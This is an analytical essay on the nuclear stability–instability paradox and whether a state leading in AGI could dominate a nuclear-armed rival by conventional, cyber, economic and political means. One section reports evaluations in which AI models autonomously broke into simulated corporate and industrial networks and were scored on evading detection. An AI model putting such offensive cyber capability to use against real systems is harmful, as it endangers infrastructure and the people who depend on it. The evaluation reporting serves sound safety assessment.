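# AGI Dominance Below the Nuclear Threshold and the Stability–Instability Paradox

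## Secure nuclear arsenals and the fighting that continues beneath them

The stability–instability paradox is the claim that when two rivals can each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, nuclear war between them becomes very unlikely, but smaller conflicts become safer to start and therefore more likely. Strategists developed this part of nuclear deterrence theory in the 1950s and 1960s, with a Soviet invasion of Western Europe in mind. Others have since applied it to India and Pakistan, Russia and NATO, and the United States and China.

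The paradox also bears on a newer question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans. If one state (the AGI leader) gets far ahead of a nuclear-armed rival (the laggard) whose arsenal would survive any attack, could it still subdue that rival by conventional, cyber, economic and political means? Such power, which would leave the laggard's nuclear deterrent in place, can be called subnuclear dominance. Whether AI could find and destroy the arsenal is a separate question.

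### What makes an arsenal secure

A state has a secure second strike if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depends on the forces that would survive a first strike, not just on owning nuclear weapons. He was responding to a common opinion that two nuclear arsenals would produce a stalemate by themselves.

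The United States had this problem at the time because its bombers were vulnerable to a surprise attack. Until it could protect them, it planned to strike at the first sign that Moscow was preparing to attack. The Soviet Union, whose forces were also vulnerable, adopted a similar doctrine in the 1960s. In *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a Japanese study of how nuclear and lesser conflict interact, Kurita describes how each side had a reason to strike first mainly because the other might. The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling thought that the chief motive for starting a total war might be "the fear of being a poor second for not going first".

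The solution to the pressure to strike first was for each side to accept that the other's retaliatory force should be safe. If neither can disarm the other, neither gains by striking first. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which two rivals each have a secure second strike against the other. American planners once required that the surviving force be able to destroy 25 per cent of the enemy's population and 50 per cent of its industry, though few people now insist on those figures. Oddly, this reasoning led arms controllers to favour inaccurate missiles that could only hit cities over accurate ones that could hit other missiles, and to treat missile defences as a danger.

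Secure nuclear arsenals remove one cause of war, the hasty strike by a frightened government. They do much less to stop a government that attacks because it wants something. Stopping that kind of attack depends on the nuclear threshold, the point in a conflict at which a state would use nuclear weapons. The threshold varies with the stakes, so nobody can identify it from a map, and a government may not know its own threshold until it reaches it.

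This kind of uncertainty invites probing. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling compares the prober to a child told not to go in the water, who first dangles his feet, then stands, then wades. Each step is too small to provoke a reaction, and no single step is clearly the violation. Schelling called these salami tactics. They do not always work, because a defender who sometimes reacts when it doesn't have to makes every small step risky.

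### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence keeps a rival from acting. Schelling coined the word compellence for the harder task of making a rival change what it is already doing. The two differ in who has to move. A driver who parks across a road deters an oncoming driver, who must then decide whether to crash. A driver who threatens to ram a parked car unless it moves has to be going too fast to stop, and has to convince the other driver of that while there is still time to move.

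Compellence also usually means harming the rival until it gives way, so the threatener must be able to bear inflicting that harm for as long as it takes. A huge threat works poorly for this. If someone holding a large bomb promises to throw it unless another person moves, the threat is not believable until the bomb is in the air, when it is too late.

Slow pressure avoids part of this difficulty. In June 1945 French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied plans and had said they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman stopped their supplies, and because they depended on American stores, the threat of being cut off was enough to make them withdraw. If an AGI leader blockades a laggard or restricts its access to trade or technology, the measure has little effect at first, and the laggard has to decide whether to turn the dispute violent. An invasion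 would test the laggard's nuclear threshold immediately.

### Snyder's paradox

The British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart had stated the core of the paradox by 1954, arguing that to the extent the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely, it made limited local aggression more likely. But scholars usually cite the political scientist Glenn Snyder's 1965 essay "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror". Snyder wrote that others had often made the point that the more stable the strategic nuclear balance, the less stable the overall balance at lower levels of violence. If neither side could disarm the other and both knew it, he wrote, they would be less inhibited about starting a conventional war, and even about limited use of nuclear weapons.

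Snyder never used the phrase "stability–instability paradox", and he was less committed to the idea than later writers suggest. In *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), the arms control specialist Michael Krepon cites Snyder's qualification that "one could argue precisely the opposite", which few people quote. The political scientist Robert Jervis put the claim more generally in 1984, arguing that as relations between two rivals become more stable at the level of total nuclear war, they become less stable in smaller conflicts.

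Behind Snyder's version lay a particular worry. Western governments took it that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had the stronger conventional forces in Europe, and from 1954 the United States relied on threatening massive nuclear retaliation against any attack. Once the Soviet Union could retaliate in kind, carrying out the threat meant suicide. The argument runs in steps:

1. Each side can retaliate after any first strike, and both know it.
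2. A strategic nuclear strike in reply to a conventional attack would therefore ruin the state that ordered it.
3. The attacker sees this, and stops believing the threat of such a strike.
4. Nuclear weapons then deter only nuclear weapons. Below that level the contest returns to what Snyder called "something approaching its pre-nuclear dimensions".
5. The side with the stronger conventional forces can use them.

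The first three steps establish that a calm government would not answer a conventional attack with a strategic nuclear strike. The fourth also assumes, without support from the first three, that both sides believe the fighting can be stopped before it becomes nuclear. That assumption fails if the losing side, facing conquest, decides that it has little left to lose, a possibility that Kurita calls rational nuclear escalation. It also fails if leaders lose control of events. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose dispute with the deterrence theorist Kenneth Waltz is a subject of The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, stresses this second danger. He argues that "imperfect humans inside imperfect organizations" look after the weapons and cannot be counted on to behave as a rational state would.

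An attacker's belief that it can control the risks is enough to start a war, but keeping the war limited takes restraint by both sides. Such confidence seems to be common. Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), cites a study of deterrence failures by Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who found that nearly all states that challenged a deterrent threat had believed they could calculate the risks and keep the unacceptable ones in check, though some must have been wrong or lucky.

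Even if one grants the assumption, the paradox implies less freedom for the stronger state than it may seem to. Kurita points out that mutual vulnerability frees a state to attack only if the other side's nuclear threat had been holding it back. The state still needs a motive and an army. An AGI lead would leave the nuclear balance unchanged while widening the gap in everything else. Snyder's claim also concerned only military force. He treated interference in the internal politics of third countries separately, as part of the "balance of persuasion", so the paradox does not directly apply to a leading state that worked through elections, markets or computer networks.

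### Firm ceiling or slippery slope

People who invoke the paradox often mean different things by it. In one version, which is Snyder's argument taken at face value, both sides know that nuclear war is out of the question, so conflict below the nuclear threshold is safe in the sense that it will stay there.

In Schelling's alternative account, no limit on escalation is sure to hold. A government may be unable to threaten nuclear war credibly as a deliberate act, but it can take steps that make nuclear war more likely to start through accident, panic or loss of control. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". A crisis then becomes a contest in brinkmanship. Each side presses the other by raising a shared risk that neither fully controls, until one of them finds the risk too high for what is at stake. Even a conventional war can be a move in this contest, because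 fighting raises the danger of a larger war.

If there is a firm ceiling on escalation, a conventionally superior state should behave much as it would against a rival without nuclear weapons. It attacks where the local balance favours it, and can take more as its lead grows. If there is no ceiling, greater superiority makes an attack more likely to achieve its aim, but also makes the weaker side more likely to resort to nuclear weapons to avoid total defeat. Kurita therefore doubts that the paradox will reliably favour the strong. Jervis goes further, arguing that because of the chance of escalation, a state cannot "confidently and safely" use a local military advantage to drive a defender out of areas where the defender has deep interests.

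Where a stronger state holds back can indicate why. If it holds back only where its rival is well defended locally, those defenses are deterring it, and it expects fighting to stay below the nuclear threshold. If it holds back where the rival cares most, even when it could win easily, fear of escalation is the better explanation. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because states tend to defend most heavily what they value most.

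Weaker states can also exploit the risk of nuclear escalation. S. Paul Kapur, writing about India and Pakistan, noticed that scholars were using Snyder's term "stability–instability paradox" for something close to its reverse. A conventionally weak state that harasses a stronger neighbour is protected only if there is a real danger that a big conventional war would turn nuclear. Otherwise the neighbour could safely hit back with its full conventional strength. The term is therefore used both when nuclear weapons free strong states to fight conventionally and when they protect weak states that do so, which helps to explain why it seems to fit almost any nuclear rivalry. *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox* (Hiim and Tunsjø, 2025) uses the concept to argue that the seas of East Asia carry a higher risk of limited conventional war today than the European continent did during the Cold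 War. A commentary in E-International Relations calls it potentially misleading for the war in Ukraine.

When a weak state relies on the risk of escalation for protection, the stronger state can look for a limited conventional operation that is strong enough to win its objective but restrained enough to avoid nuclear escalation. The weaker state can respond by acquiring short-range, low-yield nuclear weapons, which make its threat to use nuclear weapons early more credible. Kurita describes this as a security dilemma in which each side takes the other's precautions for preparations to attack. This dilemma also makes the stronger state more likely to misjudge where the nuclear threshold lies.

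Cold War strategists never settled which picture was right. Some wanted to restore the nuclear threat by escaping mutual vulnerability. Others accepted vulnerability but wanted a range of limited nuclear options, and a third camp thought that even a slight risk of uncontrolled escalation would deter a Soviet invasion without special measures. Some analysts drew the odd but consistent conclusion that some instability was good for peace, since leaders had to believe a nuclear war was possible in order to fear starting one. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* contrasts their view with the ordinary one. The Warsaw Pact never invaded Western Europe, which fits the slippery slope picture better than the ceiling picture, but this is weak evidence because historians still dispute whether Moscow ever wanted to invade.

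### Resolve against strength

Jervis and others drew a much larger conclusion from the impossibility of winning a nuclear war. Their theory of the nuclear revolution holds that secure arsenals make military superiority largely useless against a nuclear rival. *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023) reconstructs the argument fairly. In a conventional contest, a state can make up for weaker will with greater force, because enough force brings victory whether or not the loser consents. When both sides have secure arsenals, neither can win that way. The outcome depends instead on which side will run the greater risk, and that depends on how much each cares about the matter in dispute.

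Theorists of the nuclear revolution expect the defender of the status quo to care more than the challenger. As d'Ambruoso explains in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution!*, they rely partly on prospect theory, the finding in psychology that losses usually hurt more than equal gains please. If they are right, the status quo should last, crises should be rare, and the military balance should be a poor predictor of who gets their way. In *The Nuclear Revolution*, Porter adds another of Jervis's implications, that even a slight chance of nuclear war deters all but the most strongly motivated challengers.

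This argument has gaps. Avey notes that if defenders reliably have the greater resolve, it is unclear why they would need to run risks, and that if both sides run them, war becomes more likely. It is also not always obvious who the defender is. Jervis himself acknowledged that two states that both want to keep what they have can still fight, because what one needs to feel safe may threaten the other. Military strength may also affect how much risk a given move creates. Standard models of brinkmanship leave strength out largely by assumption, as Robert Powell observes, but newer ones, such as Schram's in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, include it.

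Sceptics mainly object that nuclear-armed states do not behave as if superiority were useless. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press point out that such states still race for arms, collect allies, compete for strategic territory and watch the balance of power closely. Porter summarises several reasons Lieber and Press give for this. A secure arsenal takes a long time to build, and a rival may find a way to threaten it again. A state may also need its nuclear weapons to deter conventional attacks, and the ability to retaliate against cities may not be a convincing enough deterrent. Brendan Green, who studied American policy in the 1970s, adds that states also compete because of how rivals may perceive the balance. President Carter came to office wanting to rely less on nuclear weapons, but competed anyway for fear that Moscow would come to believe it had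 the edge.

Most of Lieber and Press's reasons apply only to arsenals that are not yet secure or may not stay so. Their reason about conventional attack applies even when retaliation is secure. It is the one that matters for an AGI leader, because a laggard with a safe arsenal could still have trouble deterring moves that fall well short of threatening its survival. Green's point also applies to secure arsenals, since a lead that changes what governments believe about each other can have effects before anyone uses it.

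The two camps disagree less about war itself than the titles of their works suggest. The sceptics concede that nuclear war and major conventional war between nuclear-armed states are unlikely, as Avey stresses, so most of the dispute is about competition short of that. d'Ambruoso, who defends the theory, concedes that crises have been more frequent than it predicted and that the superpowers built far more weapons than deterrence required. But d'Ambruoso maintains that crises have stayed limited in intensity, since nuclear-armed states do not invade one another in large numbers.

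Such a cap still leaves an AGI leader considerable room. A state could lose a distant partner, an export market or a technological position without anyone crossing its border, and it is unlikely to risk its cities over every such loss. It might well risk them to save its government or core territory. The limit of what an AGI leader could take lies somewhere between these two kinds of loss, and theory alone cannot determine where. The best available evidence on which kinds of advantage remain useful under mutual deterrence, and over what stakes, is the record since 1945 of stronger states trying to get their way with nuclear-armed rivals.

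## How an AGI lead might bring dominance while nuclear deterrence holds

The term subnuclear dominance comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (an AI entrepreneur). They expect superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) to speed up every kind of military invention. They divide the possible results into two tiers. Subnuclear dominance would let a state project power widely and subdue adversaries "without disrupting nuclear deterrence". A strategic monopoly would upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals at one state's mercy.

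The paper's lower tier includes a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics, and next-generation drones. A strategic monopoly would require more, such as sensors that expose submarines or a missile defence that stops retaliation. The list doesn't explain how a state with better drones and cyberweapons would subdue a rival that can still destroy its cities.

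Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already made a bolder case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). His main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the American-led coalition in numbers, and had plenty of time to dig in. But the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced, and in a 100-hour ground war it destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large a military advantage, because AIs doing research would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

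Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the example shows what advanced weapons do to an army, but not whether a government would dare to use them against a state that can retaliate. Aschenbrenner avoids this problem by predicting that superintelligence could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cheap satellites and interceptors could have that effect. If either is right, the leader gets a strategic monopoly, but the claim about subnuclear dominance is that the leader could prevail even if both are wrong.

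The defence analyst Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), lists the powers that enthusiasts expect AGI to bring: irresistible military and cyber offence, strategic defences that make the leader invulnerable, explosive economic growth, and information tools that can "reprogram" a rival's politics. Only the strategic defences would cancel the laggard's nuclear deterrent, so the other powers would give the leader an advantage while leaving that deterrent in place.

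### Conventional force

An AGI leader could field far more drones than its rival, find targets faster, and replace its losses more cheaply. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories turning out billions of drones. Pimpale more modestly forecasts that, even without progress in robotics, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

Pimpale's evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending and administration another 21 to 22 per cent, and most of both is office work. Even if AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold saving has to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale thinks it would, and gives the example of the star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation.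 One can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Such savings are plausible for specialised parts made in small numbers, but less obvious for explosives, fuel or steel.

The political scientist James Fearon, whose chapter in the RAND collection is the fullest reply to claims of AGI dominance, doubts that good designs would quickly become military forces. Even a brilliant drone swarm design requires factories and trained units, and getting them involves thousands of decisions on which people and organisations disagree. He suspects that the state that used AGI to make its defence industry radically more efficient would gain the most militarily, and that this depends more on competent government than on AGI. He also guesses that AGI will favour defence once several states have it, because attackers have to cross ground and expose themselves to better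 sensors and more accurate fire.

With conventional superiority, the leader could demand that a laggard withdraw from disputed islands or stop arming a partner, and could impose some of these demands by force if refused. The laggard's partners would be easier targets than the laggard itself. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect the leader to pick proxy fights "with impunity", since nuclear powers customarily keep such wars non-nuclear and the side with the stronger non-nuclear forces can usually expect to win them.

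The laggard could respond with mobile launchers, submarines and decoys, which protect conventional missiles for much the same reasons they protect nuclear ones. If it were losing on its own soil, it could also threaten to use nuclear weapons, a last resort that Iran did not have when American forces used AI targeting there in 2026.

Aschenbrenner suggests a more direct method, drone swarms that could kill every opposing leader and official along with their families. A government might make large concessions to avoid this. But it could also arrange for its missiles to be launched even if its leaders were killed. Goldstein and Salib mention two ways to do this: giving launch authority to more people, and building a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone regularly stops it. Either would raise the risk of accidental nuclear war for both countries.

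### Cyber attack

The evidence about what AI can already do is much better for hacking than for drones or growth. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that these two OpenAI models, working without human help, broke through the hardest simulated company network the institute has built in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The network, called Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. No model had beaten the earlier network, which was small and weakly defended, until April 2026. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

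The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A government attacking a rival would presumably remove the safeguards too, so their absence matters less for war than for crime. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. When the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, the model succeeded every time at simulated network attacks but scored only 52 per cent at evading detection, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

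Before releasing Astra, OpenAI nonetheless said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Industrial equipment is also within reach. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got through AISI's simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 tries.

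With much stronger tools of this kind, an AGI leader might shut down a laggard's power grid, ports and banks, or cut off its commanders just as the leader's forces moved. It could then demand a ceasefire or a withdrawal while the laggard was still in disorder.

Coercing a state would take much more than compromising one company network, even a well-protected one. The leader would have to enter many different systems, stay hidden in them for months, and make them fail together on a chosen day. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out that an attacker can't test its malware on a rival's real nuclear command network, because the test might look like the start of a war. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of power grids and air defences. If the leader makes a threat specific enough to be believed, the laggard learns where to look for the flaw.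 If the leader attacks first and makes its demands afterwards, the laggard starts repairs at once.

Britain's experience in 2026 suggests how quickly the capability reaches real attacks. In September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that an official at the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw an advantage for attackers, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. Software makers were then patching flaws at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise", though Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that none of the weaknesses involved was new. Most of the victims were organisations that had neglected basic precautions. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure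 within two years.

A laggard could patch its systems with whatever AI it had, disconnect the most important ones and keep manual backups. It could also retaliate in kind, and a leader that had automated its whole economy would have more to lose from a successful attack, though it would probably have better defences too. States often use the same satellites and networks to command nuclear and conventional forces, a practice known as entanglement. Winter-Levy warns that anything resembling a cyberattack on nuclear command could set off rapid escalation. A leader that wants to stay below the nuclear threshold therefore has to avoid attacking some of the laggard's most valuable systems.

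### Growth and control of chips

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that because AI agents turn capital into labour, a state's economic power will depend on how capable its AI is and how many advanced chips it has to run it on. Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth could reach tens of per cent a year. If two states started with equal economies, and the leader's grew by 30 per cent a year while the laggard's grew by 3 per cent, the leader's would be about ten times as large after ten years. But the American economy is already some 15 times the size of Russia's, by Winter-Levy's figure, and size alone has not let the United States dictate to Russia.

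Faster growth would help the leader more through what it could buy or withhold. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same volume as Fearon, proposes making access to new chips, chip design tools and large cloud computing services conditional on following agreed safety rules. Violators could be cut off from exports or even have their hardware remotely deactivated, and then face tariffs, financial restrictions or a full embargo. Brundage wants these measures to prevent accidents and misuse, but an AGI leader could attach other conditions to the same chips, such as requiring the laggard to limit its military AI or drop a territorial claim.

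Truman used this kind of slow pressure successfully against the French in 1945, and a nuclear arsenal is a poor defence against it because no government can plausibly threaten to destroy the world over an export licence. But if an embargo were severe enough to cause hunger or bring down the laggard's government, the laggard might see a nuclear threat as less dangerous than doing nothing.

More often the laggard would look for substitutes. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win, thought in 2024 that China could manage with domestic chips that delivered a half or a third of the performance per dollar. China had also built about as much new generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and Aschenbrenner expected it to steal American algorithms or finished models if the laboratories did not improve their security. Mueller adds that Beijing might be content to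 let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the technology and try to use it better. Chip controls are therefore likely to work best early on and become less effective over time. But if AGI makes growth compound fast enough, an early advantage may be all the leader needs.

### Influence and allies

A leader with the best medicines, the cheapest weapons and the fastest-growing market would have a lot to offer other countries. Brundage includes early access to the commercial fruits of AI among the rewards for states that follow the safety rules. If the leader offered a laggard's allies the same rewards for closing the laggard's military bases or changing suppliers, it could draw them away one at a time. The laggard can match the offers or pressure the ally, but its nuclear weapons at best deter an attack on the ally and don't help keep an ally that wants to leave.

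Interference inside the laggard is harder to judge. Mueller's enthusiasts think AGI could manipulate a rival's political system, and at the extreme a leader might try to get a friendlier government into office. Fearon considers it fanciful that AGI could get a large majority of people to believe whatever its owner wanted. He expects AI propaganda to leave people more divided and less willing to trust anyone, as social media already has in the more democratic countries. A leader could not easily steer a country that way, but it might be satisfied with a rival too divided to resist. It would also face a nuclear-armed state in turmoil, whose government might be less able to make or keep a bargain.

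Laggards differ in how exposed they are. A closed state can censor its media and cut foreign networks, with some harm to its economy and science. A democracy that did the same would give up some of the freedoms it is defending.

### Fearon's auction in risk

Fearon uses the term AGI broadly enough to include superintelligence, and he grants that an AGI leader might have an enormous economy and swarms of highly effective drones. He applies the theory of the nuclear revolution to AGI, starting from Schelling's point that nuclear weapons were revolutionary less for their size than because they let a state hurt an enemy's population without first defeating its army. A state that has lost on the conventional battlefield can therefore still raise the risk of nuclear war, or use a few nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, and a serious conflict between two states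 with secure nuclear arsenals to an auction in which each side bids by accepting risk.

In an invented example of the auction, the laggard would lose 5 units by giving up a province, and either side would lose 100 in a nuclear war. The laggard should stand firm as long as the chance of war is below 5 per cent. If the province is worth only 1 unit to the leader, the leader should back down once the chance reaches about 1 per cent. A better army changes neither threshold. The leader could improve its position by reducing the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war, but an intact deterrent rules that out. It could still ask for something the laggard values less.

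Fearon thinks early users of AGI may be able to seize "marginal territory", as Azerbaijan did with the help of drones in Nagorno-Karabakh, a region it disputed with Armenia. He does not think AGI would much improve a state's ability to take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed rival, or to coerce it on vital interests. New ways to hurt a rival's population from a distance would add little, because each side can already threaten to destroy the other's cities. His example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a minuscule economy. It would be nearly helpless against a determined great power if it had neither nuclear weapons nor a powerful ally, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. American superiority has given Washington no noticeable ability to make it stop building weapons.

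Fearon himself makes one exception, for a case in which only one side has AGI and can remove every intruder from its own systems while disabling the other's communications, sensors and targeting. That, he writes, "could greatly empower conventional operations, at least in the short run". If both sides can get into each other's military networks, he thinks both could become a little more cautious, because neither can be sure that its own weapons will work. He doesn't know whether the one-sided case is realistic, or whether the victim would notice in advance. In his view, AI that made attackers much better would probably also improve defence, which is a reason to expect the advantage to disappear once the laggard caught up.

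This concession is larger than Fearon's brief treatment suggests. An AGI lead would be a one-sided advantage, and AI has advanced most visibly in cyber since the chapter appeared in 2025. The exception still doesn't extend to conquest, because a laggard whose radars had been disabled would still have its nuclear forces. But the leader might gain time to seize something before the laggard could respond. The laggard would then have to rely on compellence, threatening nuclear war to reverse a loss that had already happened.

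### Technological and political supremacy

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reach similar conclusions in the 80,000 Hours interview. They use the term "balance of nerves" for what Fearon calls an auction, and they expect coercion to reach its limit over matters such as the rival's territorial integrity and its regime's survival. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength and still can't make it do things it strongly objects to. Winter-Levy calls the record of sanctions, information operations and cyber operations against nuclear-armed states "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

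They also doubt that technological superiority makes adversaries obey, even those without nuclear weapons. The United States had clearly better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars. It was also the only nuclear power for several years after 1945 but did not use that position to dictate to the Soviet Union, partly because American leaders thought the public would not accept a preventive nuclear attack.

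The two lost wars are weaker evidence than they first appear. In both, the United States was trying to decide who would govern a country, which is more than an AGI leader need attempt. It was also short of things that AGI might supply, such as administrators and analysts who understood the country and its language. North Korea is the better comparison because it has a small nuclear arsenal and is far poorer than the United States. But North Korea had little trade or influence to lose, and a laggard with worldwide commerce and many allies would have far more for a leader to target.

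Winter-Levy accepts that new technologies may in some ways "route around" nuclear weapons, and both accept that very fast AI progress could change their assessment. If AI went from below human ability to well above it within months, the leader might gain advantages faster than others could adapt. Winter-Levy expects slow institutions to delay the leader even then, because armed forces have to test a new system and rewrite their plans before relying on it.

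### Dominance without conquest

Both replies make a good case that an AGI leader could not conquer a nuclear-armed rival, or simply order it to disarm or change its government. They deal much less with what else the rival could lose. Fearon allows that it might lose marginal territory. Goldstein and Salib, who also assume that deterrence holds, conclude that a United States that lost the AGI race could still defend its own soil but could no longer police the world. For instance, it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A country in that position would be dominated in an ordinary sense of the word.

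Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's definition combines projecting power widely with subduing adversaries, and a state could do the first without the second. Projecting power widely looks achievable while nuclear deterrence holds, provided the AGI lead is large and lasts. Subduing adversaries is achievable only if it means beating them in places they won't risk a nuclear war for.

The auction has a weakness too, because it needs something definite to bid on. A leader that wanted a great deal could use salami tactics, asking for it in pieces that are each worth less to the laggard than even a slight risk of nuclear war. Growth and the loss of allies may involve no demand, so a laggard that is simply falling behind has no move by the leader to deter. To stop the decline, the laggard would have to start a crisis itself and insist that the leader share its technology or slow down. That would be compellence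 again, this time over a loss that had not fully happened.

The laggard's main protection against piecemeal losses is uncertainty about where its nuclear threshold lies. Fearon gives Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan as examples of disputes in which states may care enough to run nuclear risks. West Berlin would have looked like marginal territory on a map, as it was half a city deep inside East Germany, and Western forces had little hope of holding it.

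## How far a stronger state can press a nuclear-armed rival: Berlin and Cuba

Soviet forces around West Berlin were far stronger than the Western garrison. In 1958, and again in 1961, Moscow demanded that the Western allies leave, and both times it dropped the demand. In October 1962 the United States had the stronger forces around Cuba. It demanded that the Soviet Union remove the nuclear missiles it had just placed there, and the Soviet Union did. Local military strength therefore can't explain both outcomes.

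### Force against risk

Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) adds military strength to the theory of brinkmanship by including a trade-off that governments have faced in real crises. Sending more force raises a state's chance of winning if the crisis stays under control, but it also raises the risk of nuclear war.

In Powell's model, the challenger decides how much force to send, and the defender then decides how steeply nuclear risk will rise with that force, for instance by putting its nuclear weapons on higher alert. Powell explained in a Saltzman Institute lecture, *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power* (2012), that the challenger's choice depends on which side cares more about the dispute. A challenger that knows it cares more adds force until the extra nuclear risk offsets the extra chance of victory. A challenger that knows the defender cares more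 keeps its operation small to limit how far the defender can raise the risk. Neither case produces a real contest of nerves. The dangerous crises come when it is unclear who cares more, because the challenger may then send a great deal of force and both sides may run a high risk.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the prize is worth 1 to the challenger and a nuclear war would be a loss of 50. A modest force has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a larger one has a 90 per cent chance, so the extra force is worth 0.3. Each percentage point of nuclear risk adds an expected loss of 0.5, which is 1 per cent of 50. The extra force is therefore worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.6 percentage points of nuclear risk. If a nuclear war would be a loss of 500, the limit falls to 0.06 points. No government can estimate the risk of nuclear war that finely, so the challenger cannot know whether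 the extra force is worthwhile.

Now suppose that better technology raises the chance of winning with the modest force to 90 per cent. If the nuclear risk stays the same, the challenger gains the whole 0.3, which is roughly what an AGI leader would hope for. But the risk also depends on how the laggard reacts. A laggard that expects to hold its ground one time in ten, instead of four, has more reason to disperse its nuclear weapons, let local commanders fire them, or use one early as a warning. If these reactions add 0.6 percentage points of risk, the attack is no more attractive than it was before the technology improved, and if they add more, it is less attractive.

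Some theoretical work supports this worry. In the model from Even Hellan Larsen's *Deliberate Nuclear First Use in an Era of Asymmetry*, presented at the University of Oslo, conventional inferiority gives the weaker side a reason to use a few nuclear weapons coercively. Powell (2003) similarly found that American missile defence would probably raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States unless it was extremely effective, even though it would also give the United States somewhat more freedom of action and make a small nuclear state more likely to back down.

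The leader could also use its technology more cautiously, accepting the old 60 per cent chance but achieving it with a smaller, quicker operation that frightened the laggard less. Whether an AGI lead makes nuclear war more or less likely depends partly on which approach the leader chooses.

Powell also derives a version of the stability–instability paradox. If each addition of force adds a lot of nuclear risk, large operations become too dangerous and challengers turn to small ones. Intense fighting then becomes less likely and low-level fighting more likely. Snyder expected a stable nuclear balance to make conventional war more likely, whereas in Powell's version instability pushes conflict down to lower levels. A laggard that kept its arsenal on a hair trigger might therefore prevent an invasion but face more frequent small encroachments.

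### Short wars and long ones

Schram disputes Powell's assumption that more force always means more nuclear risk, arguing that most of the danger comes from how long a war lasts. The longer two nuclear-armed states fight, the more chances there are for a false warning, a misread map or an attack on the wrong command post. Evenly matched armies fight for longer, so a lopsided war may be safer.

In Schram's model, a war can end conventionally or in a nuclear exchange. If one side's chance of winning is *p*, the war ends conventionally at the rate α/[*p*(1 − *p*)], which is lowest when the sides are equal, and turns nuclear at a constant rate *n*. The chance that it ends in a nuclear exchange is *n* divided by the sum of the two rates. The appendix to Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) gives α = 0.1 and *n* = 0.04 for one of the article's graphs. With these values, an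 even war has a 9.1 per cent chance of turning nuclear, compared with 8.8 per cent at odds of 60 to 40 and 3.5 per cent at 90 to 10. In this example, technology that raised a state's chance of winning from 60 to 90 per cent would lower the nuclear risk by about five percentage points.

The two models differ so sharply because they make different assumptions about how the losing state would respond. Schram considers only disputes in which nobody would deliberately start a nuclear war to keep the prize. A beaten state in this model accepts its loss, and the danger comes from accidents during the dispute. That assumption may be reasonable when the prize is a remote island or a partner's border province, but not when it is a laggard's capital. Schram also lets only the defender build up its forces, and notes that the results would not always hold if the challenger could arm too.

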